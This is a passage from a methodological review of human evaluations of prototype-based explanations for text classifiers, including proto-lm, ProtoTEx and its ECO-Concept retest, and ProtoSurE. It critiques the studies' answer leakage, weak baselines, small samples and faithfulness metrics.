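The larger leads look more reliable. Prototypes beat Guided Backprop by 12 points on SST-2 and Integrated Gradients by 7.7 points on QNLI, both outside the margin of error with either count. But these margins are calculated as if every judgment were independent. If only three people saw each kind of explanation, one worker who clicked at random instead of being right 90% of the time would have lowered the average by 13 points, which is more than any of the gaps between prototypes and highlighted words.

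### A model that is almost always right

Xie and colleagues used their most accurate model for each task, which was built on BART for SST-2 (97.0% accuracy) and on RoBERTa for QNLI (94.6%). A person who always recognized the true sentiment of a review would therefore match the SST-2 model's output about 97% of the time without knowing anything about the model. Workers who saw prototypes matched it 90.0% of the time.

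Real workers sometimes misread a review. Suppose a worker gives the true sentiment with probability h, whether or not the model is right. The worker matches the model when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected replication rate is

0.97h + 0.03(1 − h) = 0.03 + 0.94h

A worker who reads 93% of reviews correctly would score 90%, the result for prototypes, while one who reads 90% correctly would score about 87%, the result for LIME. A small difference in how carefully workers read could therefore account for the entire lead of prototypes over LIME.

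Very few examples in the test could show whether workers understood the model or just the review. Since the model was 97% accurate, we would expect one or two errors in 50 reviews, and there is about a 22% chance that there were none. Even if the prototypes had helped workers identify every error, this could have added only about 3 points to the score they would get by relying on the true sentiment. Hase and Bansal had avoided this problem by making correct and incorrect predictions equally common.

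The researchers chose accurate models because Das and colleagues had found that the value of prototype explanations depends on the model's accuracy. This makes sense if the aim is to help people label texts, since following an accurate model leads to correct labels. But if the aim is to test whether people can predict the model's output, an accurate model makes it hard to tell whether they are thinking about the model at all.

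For the same reason, workers' accuracy in giving the true label, which the researchers also recorded, is nearly interchangeable with the replication rate. A worker's answer can match the model's output but not the true label, or the reverse, only when the model is wrong, so the two measures can differ by no more than the model's error rate on the chosen examples.

This also casts doubt on one of Xie and colleagues' explanations. Workers were slightly less accurate when they saw the model's output as well as the prototypes, which the researchers attribute to workers copying the model's mistakes. If the 50 reviews were typical of SST-2, copying every output would give about 97% accuracy. Copying mistakes could therefore lower accuracy by at most about 3 points, and seeing the output should have helped anyone who had been scoring below 97%. A small drop could easily be chance.

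The condition without explanations is the natural baseline for judging whether prototypes helped. But when Xie and colleagues discuss how prototypes help participants predict the model, they compare them with random prototypes, which are a weak baseline, as random examples were in the ProtoTEx studies. They also leave out the condition without explanations when they compare prototypes with LIME and the other highlighting methods.

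### Labels that give away the answer

The appendix contains a questionnaire from the prototype condition, which asks the worker whether the model's decision on the review "could easily be called the best korean film of 2002" was positive or negative. Below the review are five "matched reviews", one of which is only the words "of masterpiece", and each is followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive.

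This is a clear case of answer leakage, because all five labels are the same and the worker can copy the label without reading the reviews. The labels would often reveal the model's output even when it was wrong, because the nearest prototypes would then usually come from the wrong class too.

Workers also had a reason to take the shortcut. The researchers paid $0.20 per task, which they say comes to about $24 an hour, so they must have expected each task to take about 30 seconds. That is not much time to read six reviews, and the QNLI examples, each with a question and a passage, would presumably take longer.

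The results for random prototypes suggest that workers did rely on the labels. The printed questionnaire for this condition comes from the accuracy test, in which workers judged the review's sentiment themselves. It falsely describes the random prototypes as "matched reviews" that the model considers similar. The review praises a "superb performance" in a "middling film", but three of the five supposed matches are labeled negative.

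If the prediction test used the same description, workers had good reason to choose the majority label. Half of the prototypes belong to each class, so the majority label among five random prototypes would match the model's output about half the time. This fits the observed scores of 42.3% and 48.7%. By contrast, if half of the answers on SST-2 had followed the labels and the other half had given the true sentiment, the score would have been about 73%.

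A score of 42.3% is weak evidence that workers did worse than chance. Three workers who follow the same misleading labels make the same mistakes, so the sampling error depends more on the 50 examples than on the number of judgments. In about one in six samples of 50 examples, the majority label would match the output 42% of the time or less by chance.

Following the labels seems the simplest explanation for why workers who could presumably tell a good review from a bad one scored close to 50% on both tasks. They may instead have found the mismatched reviews confusing, as people in the ProtoTEx studies seem to have done, or the workers in this condition may have been less careful. If they were following the labels, workers in the main condition probably were too, and much of the difference between 42.3% and 90.0% reflects whether the labels indicated the right answer.

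Showing the five texts without their labels would have reduced the leakage, although the texts' sentiment would still have hinted at the labels. Another group could have seen only the five labels. If that group had also scored 90%, the texts would have added nothing to the score.

The questionnaire for LIME, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop shades positive words green and negative words red, and warns workers that they may disagree with the colors. It then asks them to "Choose the primary sentiment that is expressed by the following movie review." According to its caption, it measured simulatability, but the question is about the review, not the model's decision.

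Because the model is so accurate, the two questions usually have the same answer, but they encourage different behavior. The prototype group had to infer what the model did from five labeled matches, while the highlighting group could disagree with the explanation. Highlighted words can also reveal the answer, but a reader has to weigh green words against red ones to find it, while the labels on all five prototypes stated it directly. The small lead over LIME could therefore come from the question wording and the labels, even if prototypes and highlighted words were equally informative about the model.

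### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Xie and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, without human participants. They adapted two measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations that select words or passages from a text. Both measures compare the model's confidence before and after part of the text is gone. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the full text x, and r is the selected part, then

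comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model is 70% confident that a review is positive. Its confidence falls to 40% without the highlighted words and to 65% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, and sufficiency is 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the highlighted words lowers confidence a lot, and low sufficiency, meaning that keeping only those words lowers it very little.

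For proto-lm, the researchers removed prototypes instead of words by setting their weights in the final layer to zero. They also used the score of the predicted class, before the softmax step, in place of its probability, and divided by the original score:

comprehensiveness = (z − z_removed) / z

sufficiency = (z − z_kept) / z

Here z is the original score, z_removed is the score without the chosen prototypes, and z_kept is the score with only those prototypes. If the chosen prototypes contribute 3 to a score of 4 and the rest contribute 1, comprehensiveness is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 and sufficiency is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25.

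These two numbers always add up to 1 for the same set of prototypes, because proto-lm's score is a sum. Sufficiency therefore adds no information once comprehensiveness is known. With highlighted words, the two measures can conflict, since a language model does not simply add up the effects of separate words.

The researchers removed or kept the most similar 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the prototypes and averaged the results over four datasets. Comprehensiveness generally rose as they removed more, and sufficiency generally fell as they kept more. Removing the least similar prototypes made relatively little difference. They take these results as evidence that the explanations are faithful.

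Most of this pattern follows from how the model works. The most similar prototypes usually belong to the predicted class and have positive weights, so removing more of them lowers the score further. The least similar ones tend to contribute little because their similarities are small. Removing random prototypes from the predicted class would have been a stricter test of whether the most similar ones matter more than others that support the same answer.

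The score can also change without much change in the model's confidence. If the two class scores are 8 and 0, removing prototypes that contribute 2 to the first score gives a comprehensiveness of 0.25. The model is still more than 99% confident in its prediction if the other score stays the same.

In a model with 1,000 prototypes, the smallest set in the test contains ten, but the workers saw only five. The test could therefore give a good result even if those five contributed very little.

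### The displayed text was missing from the test

All three researchers later co-wrote *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), in which they reject their own faithfulness result and call the earlier experiments "faulty". Proto-lm does not use the training texts it shows people when it calculates a prediction. The 2023 test measured how removing prototypes changed the score, so it could not detect whether the displayed texts represented those prototypes accurately.

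Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and its text in models trained on two datasets, and found that the distance was never zero. They also object that proto-lm chooses which prototypes to show by similarity alone, ignoring the weights, so it may leave out the prototype that contributed most.

They even call comprehensiveness and sufficiency results for the original proto-lm "meaningless". That seems too strong, because the test did measure how much groups of prototypes contribute to the score, which is part of faithfulness. A distance above zero also doesn't show how misleading a text is, since a text very close to its prototype could be a good substitute. But the workers saw texts, so the test cannot support the claim that what they saw was faithful.

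Even when researchers apply the measures to highlighted words, their intended use in *ERASER*, high scores can be misleading. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) wrapped a movie-review classifier in a program that detected whether words were missing from a text. The program returned the classifier's normal output for complete reviews and whatever confidence would improve the score for the others. This raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for one highlighting method and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly highlighted words, without changing the classifier's performance on complete reviews.

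The trick works because a review with words missing looks different from an ordinary one. Proto-lm's version of the test is less exposed to this problem because the language model still receives the complete review and only the final layer changes. But the final layer was never trained with so many prototypes missing, so its scores under those conditions may not show how it normally uses prototypes.

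### No link to the workers' answers

Xie and colleagues did not connect the faithfulness test to the user study. The faithfulness test averaged results over four datasets, while the user study used about 50 examples from each of two. They did not report whether workers predicted the model's output better on examples where the displayed prototypes contributed more to the score.

The two kinds of result need not go together. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) warns that explanations resembling those written by people may not have high sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Measures of faithfulness can also disagree with each other. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls their consistency "questionable" and cites a case where the explanations that did best on one measure had the worst sufficiency.

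To connect the two tests, the researchers could have calculated how much of each example's score came from the five displayed prototypes, then compared this share with the workers' answers. This would have required hiding the prototypes' labels and using a harder task, because workers made only about 15 mistakes in every 150 judgments on SST-2. The questionnaire showed the labels, so a worker who saw five prototypes labeled "positive" could have copied the label and been right about a positive prediction, even if those prototypes supplied only 2% of its score.

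## The ECO-Concept retest of ProtoTEx

In May 2025, three years after the original ProtoTEx studies, Sun and colleagues retrained ProtoTEx and compared it with their own system, ECO-Concept. People rated ProtoTEx's prototypes poorly and often could not tell what the examples for a prototype had in common. Yet people who saw ProtoTEx's explanations predicted its output well.

### How ECO-Concept works

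ProtoTEx compares each prototype with a whole text, while ECO-Concept works word by word. Its encoder turns each word into a vector, and the system divides the word's attention among 20 learned points, which Sun and colleagues call concepts. It then adds up the attention each concept receives across the text, and each class's score is a weighted sum of these 20 totals. The explanation can therefore highlight the words that belong to each concept.

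A second stage of training uses language models to make the concepts easier to understand. GPT-4o reads the ten texts that activate a concept most strongly and either summarizes the concept in at most ten words or replies "No relation found". GPT-4o-mini then highlights the words in other texts that fit the summary. For each text, the training penalty is based on

Σ (aₗ − sₗ)²

where aₗ is the concept's attention to word l, and sₗ is 1 if GPT-4o-mini highlighted the word and 0 if it did not. Suppose a concept gives two words attention of 0.8 and 0.3, and GPT-4o-mini highlights only the first. The sum is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. If GPT-4o found no relation, every sₗ is 0, so training pushes the concept's attention towards zero.

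### Seven datasets without propaganda

Sun and colleagues gave ProtoTEx 20 prototypes, as in the original, but replaced its BART encoder with RoBERTa. None of their seven datasets contains propaganda, so the results apply to ProtoTEx's design and not to the network that Das and colleagues tested.

On most datasets, ProtoTEx was nearly as accurate as RoBERTa without prototypes (87.7% against 88.2% on beer reviews, for example). The exception was restaurant reviews with five possible star ratings, where ProtoTEx reached 61.0% and RoBERTa 68.2%. Training may have gone badly there, since the ECO-Concept paper describes a search for good training settings for ECO-Concept but not for ProtoTEx.

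GPT-4o also summarized ProtoTEx's prototypes, using five examples for each instead of ten. The table shows how many of each system's 20 prototypes or concepts GPT-4o classified as meaningful, and the results of the intruder detection test.

| Dataset | Intruder found, ProtoTEx | Intruder found, ECO-Concept | Meaningful to GPT-4o, ProtoTEx | Meaningful to GPT-4o, ECO-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
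| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 50.0% | 76.7% | 9 | 12 |
| Beer reviews | 50.0% | 75.0% | 4 | 17 |
| Hotel reviews | 48.3% | 76.7% | 8 | 15 |
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | 68.3% | 90.0% | 5 | 13 |
| News topics (AG News) | 75.0% | 90.0% | 8 | 14 |
| Real and fake news on Twitter | 73.3% | 86.7% | 9 | 12 |
| Purpose of citations (SciCite) | 35.0% | 70.0% | 9 | 12 |

The GPT-4o counts favor ECO-Concept, because its training rewarded concepts that GPT-4o could summarize. But GPT-4o's feedback seems to have made little difference. In Sun and colleagues' results, a version that appears to predate the language-model stage already had 14 meaningful concepts on beer reviews, and on the other datasets the final version gained at most one. ECO-Concept's advantage must come mostly from something else, perhaps its word-level design.

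### Finding the intruder

Each question in the intruder test showed four texts, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers recruited 42 people on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and got three answers to every question. With 20 prototypes, that makes 60 answers for each system on each dataset.

ECO-Concept did better than ProtoTEx on all seven datasets. On the Twitter news, its lead of 13 points is just within the margin of error. On the other six, its lead exceeds the margin, though only slightly on AG News. Across all the datasets, people found the intruder 57% of the time for ProtoTEx and 81% for ECO-Concept. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even if we count the three answers to each question as one.

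ProtoTEx's 35.0% on citations is 21 correct answers out of 60, where guessing would average 15. Guessing would score at least that high about one time in 20, so people may have seen almost nothing in common among those examples.

The difficulty of the test also depends on where the intruder comes from. Sun and colleagues modeled their test partly on *CRAFT* (2022), a study of image classifiers in which the intruder came from a different concept but the same class. They do not say whether their intruders also came from the same class. If they did not, a question might show three sports stories and one business story, and participants could find the intruder by topic. This could be one reason for ProtoTEx's relatively high score on AG News.

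The two systems' examples may also have looked different on screen. The instructions refer to highlighted examples, which suits ECO-Concept because it assigns attention to words. ProtoTEx matches whole texts, and the paper does not explain what was highlighted in its examples. If people had to compare four full reviews for ProtoTEx but only a few marked phrases for ECO-Concept, the display accounts for some of the difference in results.

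### Ratings given next to a summary

The same 42 people rated each prototype or concept from 1 to 5 for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility. ECO-Concept received the highest ratings on every measure for every dataset, and ProtoTEx received the lowest on most datasets. Sun and colleagues suggest that it is often hard to get both good performance and intuitive explanations from methods like ProtoTEx.

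The raters saw three examples together with GPT-4o's summary. For 16 of ProtoTEx's 20 beer prototypes, that summary was presumably "No relation found". A rater who reads this will probably say the meaning is not "clear and easy to identify", even if the examples do have something in common. To find out what people thought of the prototypes themselves, the researchers would have needed another group that saw only the examples.

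The intruder results suggest that the low ratings were not entirely due to the summaries. The researchers don't mention showing summaries in that test, and people still had more trouble with ProtoTEx's groups. But the ratings probably exaggerate the difference.

### Good predictions from poorly rated explanations

For the forward prediction test, the researchers recruited 24 people and chose 20 beer reviews and 20 AG News stories. People first classified the texts without any explanation, then saw one system's explanations and predicted its output. The comparison included Cockatiel and Concept-Shap, two methods that extract concepts from a classifier after training.

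| Explanation | Beer: accuracy | Beer: confidence | AG News: accuracy | AG News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

With ProtoTEx's explanations, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on beer reviews and 7.5 points on AG News, while average confidence fell on both. On beer reviews, ProtoTEx nearly matched ECO-Concept, although GPT-4o had identified a meaning for only four of ProtoTEx's prototypes. Each system had 60 answers, three for each of 20 questions, and 59 were correct for ECO-Concept and 57 for ProtoTEx. On AG News, the counts were 52 and 47. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

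Very few people appear to have seen each system. With four systems, two datasets and 60 answers for each system on each dataset, there were 480 predictions, or 20 for each of the 24 participants. This fits a design in which each person saw one system's explanations for one dataset. ProtoTEx's 95.0% would then come from three people.

The scores without explanations probably come from a larger group. Neither 80.8% nor 70.8% is possible with 60 answers, but both fit 240 (194 and 170 correct), so the researchers seem to have pooled the first-round answers of everyone who worked on each dataset. If so, the 14.2-point rise is the difference between the score of three people who saw ProtoTEx's explanations and the first-round score of all twelve who judged beer reviews. Those three may already have been better than average in the first round.

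Even if we treat all the answers as independent, the AG News rise of 7.5 points has a margin of error of about 12 points. The beer result is stronger, with a margin of about 7 points, but neither margin accounts for how few people took part.

### What the explanations gave away

In the second round, the explanations could have given away the answer. People saw the explanation for the same output they had to predict, and it showed how much each prototype or concept contributed to the choice between classes.

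The leakage could explain why the ratings and predictions diverged. A prototype can be meaningless to people and still contribute strongly to one class. Raters judged whether each prototype made sense, while the people predicting the output only needed to know which class the prototype supported.

The paper's example is a beer review that ends with "Avoid at all costs." The three main prototypes in ProtoTEx's explanation have the summaries "Disappointment with beer", "No relation found" and "Head retention". The second summary gives no information and the third is neutral, but the first is enough to suggest a negative output. The review alone is also enough to suggest one, since it calls the beer "sickeningly sweet".

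Some people must have learned about the output from the explanations, though, because reading the reviews carefully would not have been enough to predict it so accurately. Sun and colleagues chose the texts so that each system was right on 80% to 90% of them, which means ProtoTEx was wrong on two to four of the 20 beer reviews. People made six to 12 predictions about those reviews, and only three mistakes in all 60 predictions. They must therefore have predicted ProtoTEx's errors correctly at least half the time if it made two, and at least three-quarters of the time if it made four. They would have seen from the contributions on the screen when the output was surprising.

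On AG News, someone who ignored the explanations and always named the true topic would have matched 80% to 90% of the outputs. People who saw ProtoTEx's explanations scored 78.3%, which is no evidence that they understood the model.

Poché and colleagues showed a similar problem using language models in place of people. They replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" and added a deliberately empty method whose only concepts were the class names. It scored higher than every real concept method because it revealed what the labels meant. In another test, with the class names visible, one method described its concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship" and "Professor". The second description was much worse, but both methods averaged 71.2% on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

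A similar control for the beer test would have been a group that saw the contributions with all the summaries and examples hidden.

The round without explanations always came first, so some of the improvement could come from practice, as in the Hase and Bansal experiment. The task may also have changed, since people classified the texts themselves in the first round and predicted the system's output in the second.

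The researchers also chose beer reviews and AG News because people had scored lowest on them without explanations. If those scores were also the baseline in the table, regression to the mean alone would probably have produced some improvement.

### Why confidence fell

Sun and colleagues take the lower confidence as a sign that the other methods' explanations confused people and reduced their trust. That is possible, but confidence also fell slightly for ECO-Concept on beer reviews, from 4.52 to 4.45, while accuracy rose to 98.3%. People may just be less sure of what a model will predict than of what they think themselves. Also, confidence in an answer doesn't measure trust in the model.

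The drops for ProtoTEx were 0.24 and 0.21 points. In a group of three, one person who habitually answers 4 where another would answer 5 lowers the average by 0.33. The drops could therefore reflect who happened to be in the group.

### Language models in place of human raters

The case for using language models as raters is mainly practical. Sun and colleagues wanted to correct unclear concepts during training, so they needed new judgments after every round. Human raters would have been slow and expensive. Earlier researchers had already used language models to describe what parts of a neural network respond to, then checked whether the descriptions predicted the network's activity on new text.

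To find out whether people accepted GPT-4o's judgments, the researchers asked 42 people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with its summaries. Another 21 people rated GPT-4o-mini's highlighting.

| Dataset | Agreement with summaries | Agreement with highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 4.23 | 4.56 |
| Beer reviews | 4.21 | 4.24 |
| Hotel reviews | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Movie reviews | 4.56 | 4.62 |
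| AG News | 4.63 | 4.42 |
| Twitter news | 4.39 | 4.33 |
| Citations | 4.14 | 4.18 |

These high scores make it reasonable to use language models to improve ECO-Concept. But people rated only ECO-Concept's own concepts, and they rated the highlighting only for concepts that GPT-4o had found meaningful. Nobody checked whether GPT-4o was right to find no relation among the examples for most of ProtoTEx's beer prototypes. People also saw the language model's answer before judging it, and agreeing with a sensible summary is easier than coming up with the same one independently.

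The intruder test allows a rough check on ProtoTEx. If people recognized what a share k of the groups had in common and guessed on the rest, their accuracy would be

k + (1 − k)/4

For movie reviews, the observed 68.3% gives k = 0.58, or about 12 of the 20 prototypes, but GPT-4o found only five meaningful. For citations, k is 0.13, or about three prototypes, but GPT-4o found nine meaningful. Across the seven datasets, GPT-4o's counts for ProtoTEx have a correlation of about −0.1 with people's intruder scores, so the counts are almost no use for predicting which datasets people did well on. The correlation is about 0.5 when all four systems are included.

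People and GPT-4o were doing different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. A person can sense that one review does not fit with three others without being able to say why in ten words. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) question the assumption that something interpretable must have a short description. They gave the same intruder test to people and language models, using texts that activated particular features inside a small language model. Across 56 features, their own scores correlated at 0.84 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The language model usually did worse than they did, so its scores underestimated how interpretable the features were to people. Giving a language model the intruder questions for ProtoTEx would probably be a better substitute for human judges than asking it for summaries.

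Language models have had mixed success at predicting people's ratings of other kinds of explanation. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.69 between people's ratings and a language model's ratings of explanations for models that mostly use tables of data. They do not treat the language model's ratings as a direct substitute for people's. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people and language models preferred different explanations, and people disagreed with one another much more than the language models did. A few language-model ratings can therefore suggest more agreement than exists among the people they are meant to represent.

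*Prototype Language Models* (2026) gives these summaries a more limited role. Claude Sonnet 4 names and describes the prototypes inside a text-generating model, but its descriptions serve only as a guide to the prototypes' surface behavior. The researchers can also weaken or strengthen a prototype directly and see how the model's output changes.

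## How the studies compare in measures, samples and controls

Researchers in the six studies gave people different tasks under different controls, so the percentages do not form a ranking.

| | ProSeNet (2019) | Hase and Bansal (2020) | ProtoTEx (2022) | ProtoryNet (2023) | proto-lm (2023) | ProtoTEx retest (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Short Yelp reviews | Movie reviews; also income records | News sentences, some with propaganda | Yelp reviews | Movie reviews; questions with passages | Seven datasets of reviews, news and citations |
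| Participants | About 50 completed questionnaires | 32 students | Not reported | 111 | Three workers, possibly six | 42 for intruders and ratings, 24 for prediction |
| Items | 70 questions | Up to 32 per test | 20 sentences | 10 matches and 3 errors per model | 50 per task, possibly 100 | 20 per dataset |
| Judgments | About 875 | 2,166, of which 415 on prototypes | 540 | 333 diagnoses, plus matches | 150 or 300 per condition and task | 60 per system and dataset |
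| Measure | Matching | Forward and counterfactual prediction; ratings | Recognizing propaganda; forward prediction | Matching; ease; error diagnosis | Forward prediction; true label | Intruder detection; ratings; forward prediction; confidence |
| Comparison | Random prototypes; before and after edits | Same questions before explanations; four other methods | No explanation (propaganda task only); random examples | ProSeNet | No explanation; random prototypes; three highlighting methods | No explanation (prediction only); ECO-Concept and other methods |
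| Explained and tested items separate? | No prediction test | Yes | No | No prediction test | No | No |
| Model errors balanced? | No prediction test | Yes | Yes | Diagnosis used errors only | No | No |
| Main result | Model matched the majority on 61.8% of questions, 68.2% after edits | +9.5 points in counterfactual test; no clear forward gain | Propaganda accuracy below the unaided 59%; output predicted 50% of the time | Better matching than ProSeNet; diagnosis clearly better only for technical users | Output predicted 90.0% and 92.0% of the time | Intruder found 57% of the time; output predicted 95.0% (beer) and 78.3% (news) |

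### What people had to do

The matching tests for ProSeNet and ProtoryNet, like the intruder test in the retest, measured whether texts the model treats as similar also look similar to people. In the forward and counterfactual tests, participants answered questions about the model's output.

A system can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. In the 2025 retest, people found the intruder among ProtoTEx's beer reviews only 50% of the time but predicted ProtoTEx's output for them 95% of the time. On AG News, the intruder score was higher (75%) and the prediction score lower (78.3%). Matching and intruder tests are easier to run than prediction tests, but they are poor substitutes for them.

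The prediction scores are also hard to compare because the score a person would get by always giving the true label varies widely. That score is 50% in Hase and Bansal's forward test and in the ProtoTEx study, about 97% on proto-lm's movie reviews, and 80% to 90% in the retest.

People who saw prototypes beat that strategy by about 17 points in Hase and Bansal's forward test, only matched it in the ProtoTEx study and fell 7 points short of it on proto-lm's movie reviews. But Hase and Bansal's participants had done at least as well before they saw any explanations. Prediction scores for prototypes exceeded 75% only in the two studies that neither balanced the model's errors nor tested people on texts other than the ones explained.

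Das and colleagues describe their work as the first in language research to test whether prototype explanations help non-experts perform a task. Xie and colleagues later also recorded how often workers gave the true label, but only Das and colleagues chose a task that non-experts find hard.

None of the six studies measured trust directly. Sun and colleagues measured confidence, and the ProtoTEx results show reliance, but neither is the same as trust. Someone may follow a model they distrust because they have no better answer, or trust a model and still overrule it when they feel sure about a sentence. To separate trust from reliance, researchers would have to ask people how much they trust the model and record what they do when it is wrong.

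### Sixty answers about twenty texts

In the forward tests of ProtoTEx, in 2022 and in the retest, each score seems to come from 60 answers about 20 texts, three per text. The output is easier to predict for some texts than for others, so people who read the same text tend to be right or wrong together. A second answer about the same text therefore adds less information than an answer about a new one.

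Suppose 90% of people predict the output correctly for easy texts and 30% do so for hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The true average is 60%. If a researcher collects 60 answers about 60 different texts, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60) ≈ 0.124

or 12.4 points.

With 20 texts and three answers for each, the researcher might happen to pick too many easy texts, and the people who read each text might not be typical. Each text's score is 30 points above or below the average, so the variance between texts is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance of a single answer is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for an easy text and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for a hard one, or 0.15 on average. The margin of error is then

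1.96 × √(0.09 / 20 + 0.15 / 60) ≈ 0.164

or 16.4 points. About 34 independent answers would give the same margin, so the 60 answers contain little more than half the information they seem to.

More participants would shrink only the second term under the square root. With 600 answers about the same 20 texts, the margin would be 13.5 points, slightly wider than with 60 answers about 60 texts. No number of participants could bring it below 13.1 points without more texts. The ProtoryNet survey has the same problem, because it had the most participants of the six studies but only three errors per model.

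Researchers can reduce the problem by using the same texts in every condition, as Das and colleagues did. An easy text then raises scores in every condition, so the difference between conditions is more reliable. But the effect of an explanation can also vary from text to text. If prototypes raised accuracy by 30 points on half of all texts and lowered it by 20 on the other half, the average gain would be 5 points. With 20 texts, the margin of error would be about 11 points even with unlimited participants, so researchers could not reliably tell whether prototypes help or harm on average.

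Repeated answers from one person cause a similar problem. Hase and Bansal allowed for both kinds of repetition, which is partly why their confidence intervals are so wide.

With a fixed budget, researchers would usually learn more by adding texts than by collecting more answers about each one. Several answers per text are still useful for finding which texts people disagree about, or for taking a majority vote, as in the ProSeNet test.

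### How the baseline changes the benefit

The same score can look like a large gain, a small gain or a loss, depending on the baseline. The table compares one result from each of three studies with more than one baseline.

| Result with prototypes | Baseline | Baseline score | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| proto-lm, predicting output on movie reviews: 90.0% | Random prototypes | 42.3% | +47.7 points |
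| proto-lm, same result | Guided Backprop | 78.0% | +12.0 points |
| proto-lm, same result | LIME | 87.3% | +2.7 points |
| ProtoTEx retest, predicting output on beer reviews: 95.0% | No explanation | 80.8% | +14.2 points |
| ProtoTEx retest, same result | Concept-Shap | 83.3% | +11.7 points |
| ProtoTEx retest, same result | ECO-Concept | 98.3% | −3.3 points |
| ProtoTEx, recognizing propaganda with its prediction shown, simulated for a model that is right 75% of the time: 67% | Random examples | 44% | +23 points |
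| ProtoTEx, same result | No explanation | 59% | +8 points |
| ProtoTEx, same result | Copying every prediction | 75% | −8 points |

Deciding whether to show explanations at all requires a comparison with no explanation, while choosing which kind to show requires a comparison with other methods. If the display also includes the model's prediction, measuring what the explanation adds requires a group that sees only the prediction. None of the six studies reports a comparison with such a group.

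Showing people random examples tests whether the choice of examples matters. Das and colleagues defend random examples as a "reasonable lower-bound", citing their use in research on sentence similarity. But in their own study, people scored 15 points lower with random examples than without help. They also note that people working with AI often do worse than people or AI alone, and that researchers should therefore choose baselines carefully.

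A harder test would have shown workers the training sentences nearest to the one they were judging. Das and colleagues had already built a classifier that uses such neighbors, with a macro-F1 of 0.67 against 0.75 for ProtoTEx. But they compared the two systems only on classification and did not show the neighbors to workers. If the neighbors had helped workers as much as the prototypes did, the prototypes would have had no advantage as explanations, though ProtoTEx would still have been the better classifier.

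### Newer systems without user studies

The papers on the prototype text classifiers iProto-Trex, ProtoLens, ProtoSurE and ProtoSiTex report no test in which people judged or used the explanations. They evaluate the explanations with examples and automatic scores.

*Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) presents iProto-Trex, a system designed mainly to let users remove, add, replace or shorten prototypes. Users can suggest a replacement and rate their certainty about it from 0 to 1. In the main example, the network explains negative restaurant reviews with a long complaint about customer service, and a user suggests "They offer a bad service" instead. At a certainty of 0.5, the network uses a different long complaint, and at 1.0 it uses the user's sentence. Accuracy stays between 93.6% and 93.8%.

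The user in Friedrich and colleagues' example is hypothetical. They show that someone can change a prototype without making the classifier less accurate, and they write that "users can interact with ease", but they don't report testing this with participants. The ProSeNet researchers did collect answers from people before and after editing their prototypes.

For the automatic tests of iProto-Trex, Friedrich and colleagues used movie reviews in which people had marked the words that justified each label, and measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for those words. This shows whether the classifier responds to the words that people consider important, but those people never saw a prototype. In another automatic test, the researchers removed the top prototype for each review, and the accuracy of the version built on GPT-2 fell from 84.6% to 49.9%.

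*ProtoLens* matches each prototype to a short stretch of text within a review. Wei and Zhu (2025) report that it is more accurate than ProSeNet and ProtoryNet on all seven of their datasets. On IMDB movie reviews, its accuracy is 90.3%, compared with 86.3% for ProSeNet and 87.1% for ProtoryNet. They also describe its explanations as more intuitive and user-friendly, but they support this only with examples and their own commentary.

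Some of these examples are debatable. In one negative review, ProtoLens matches the words "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to a prototype that Wei and Zhu interpret as frustration with the film. The match has a similarity of 0.676 and a weight of −0.809, so it counts clearly against the film. Yet a person could write the same words about a film that turned out better than expected. In their discussion of Amazon product reviews, the prototype sentences praise the decor and complain about the food, which sounds more like restaurant reviews. A matching test would have shown how often readers find such explanations sensible.

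ProtoSurE explains a large language model by training a separate prototype classifier to imitate its decisions. In *Learning to Explain*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) claim that explanations based on whole sentences "enhance human comprehension significantly" compared with explanations based on single words, but they did not measure comprehension. The later version, *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference, has seven automatic measures of faithfulness and also has no participants.

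The two versions contain nearly the same worked example, a positive hotel review of three sentences. The third sentence describes a breakfast of only a few cold pastries but excellent coffee in the 2025 version, and a breakfast that exceeded expectations in the 2026 version. Both versions give this sentence a similarity of 0.75 to the breakfast prototype and a contribution of 0.45 to the positive score. An encoder would be very unlikely to give two such different sentences the same similarity, so the numbers are presumably illustrative. The example explains the calculation well, but it doesn't show what users of ProtoSurE would see.

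To show that ProtoSurE's prototypes help people predict the language model's output, Wei and colleagues would have to compare people who see the imitation's prediction and the prototypes with people who see only the prediction. The imitation agrees with the language model on 89.6% of texts on average, so people could predict the output about 90% of the time by copying the imitation's prediction, without reading any prototypes.

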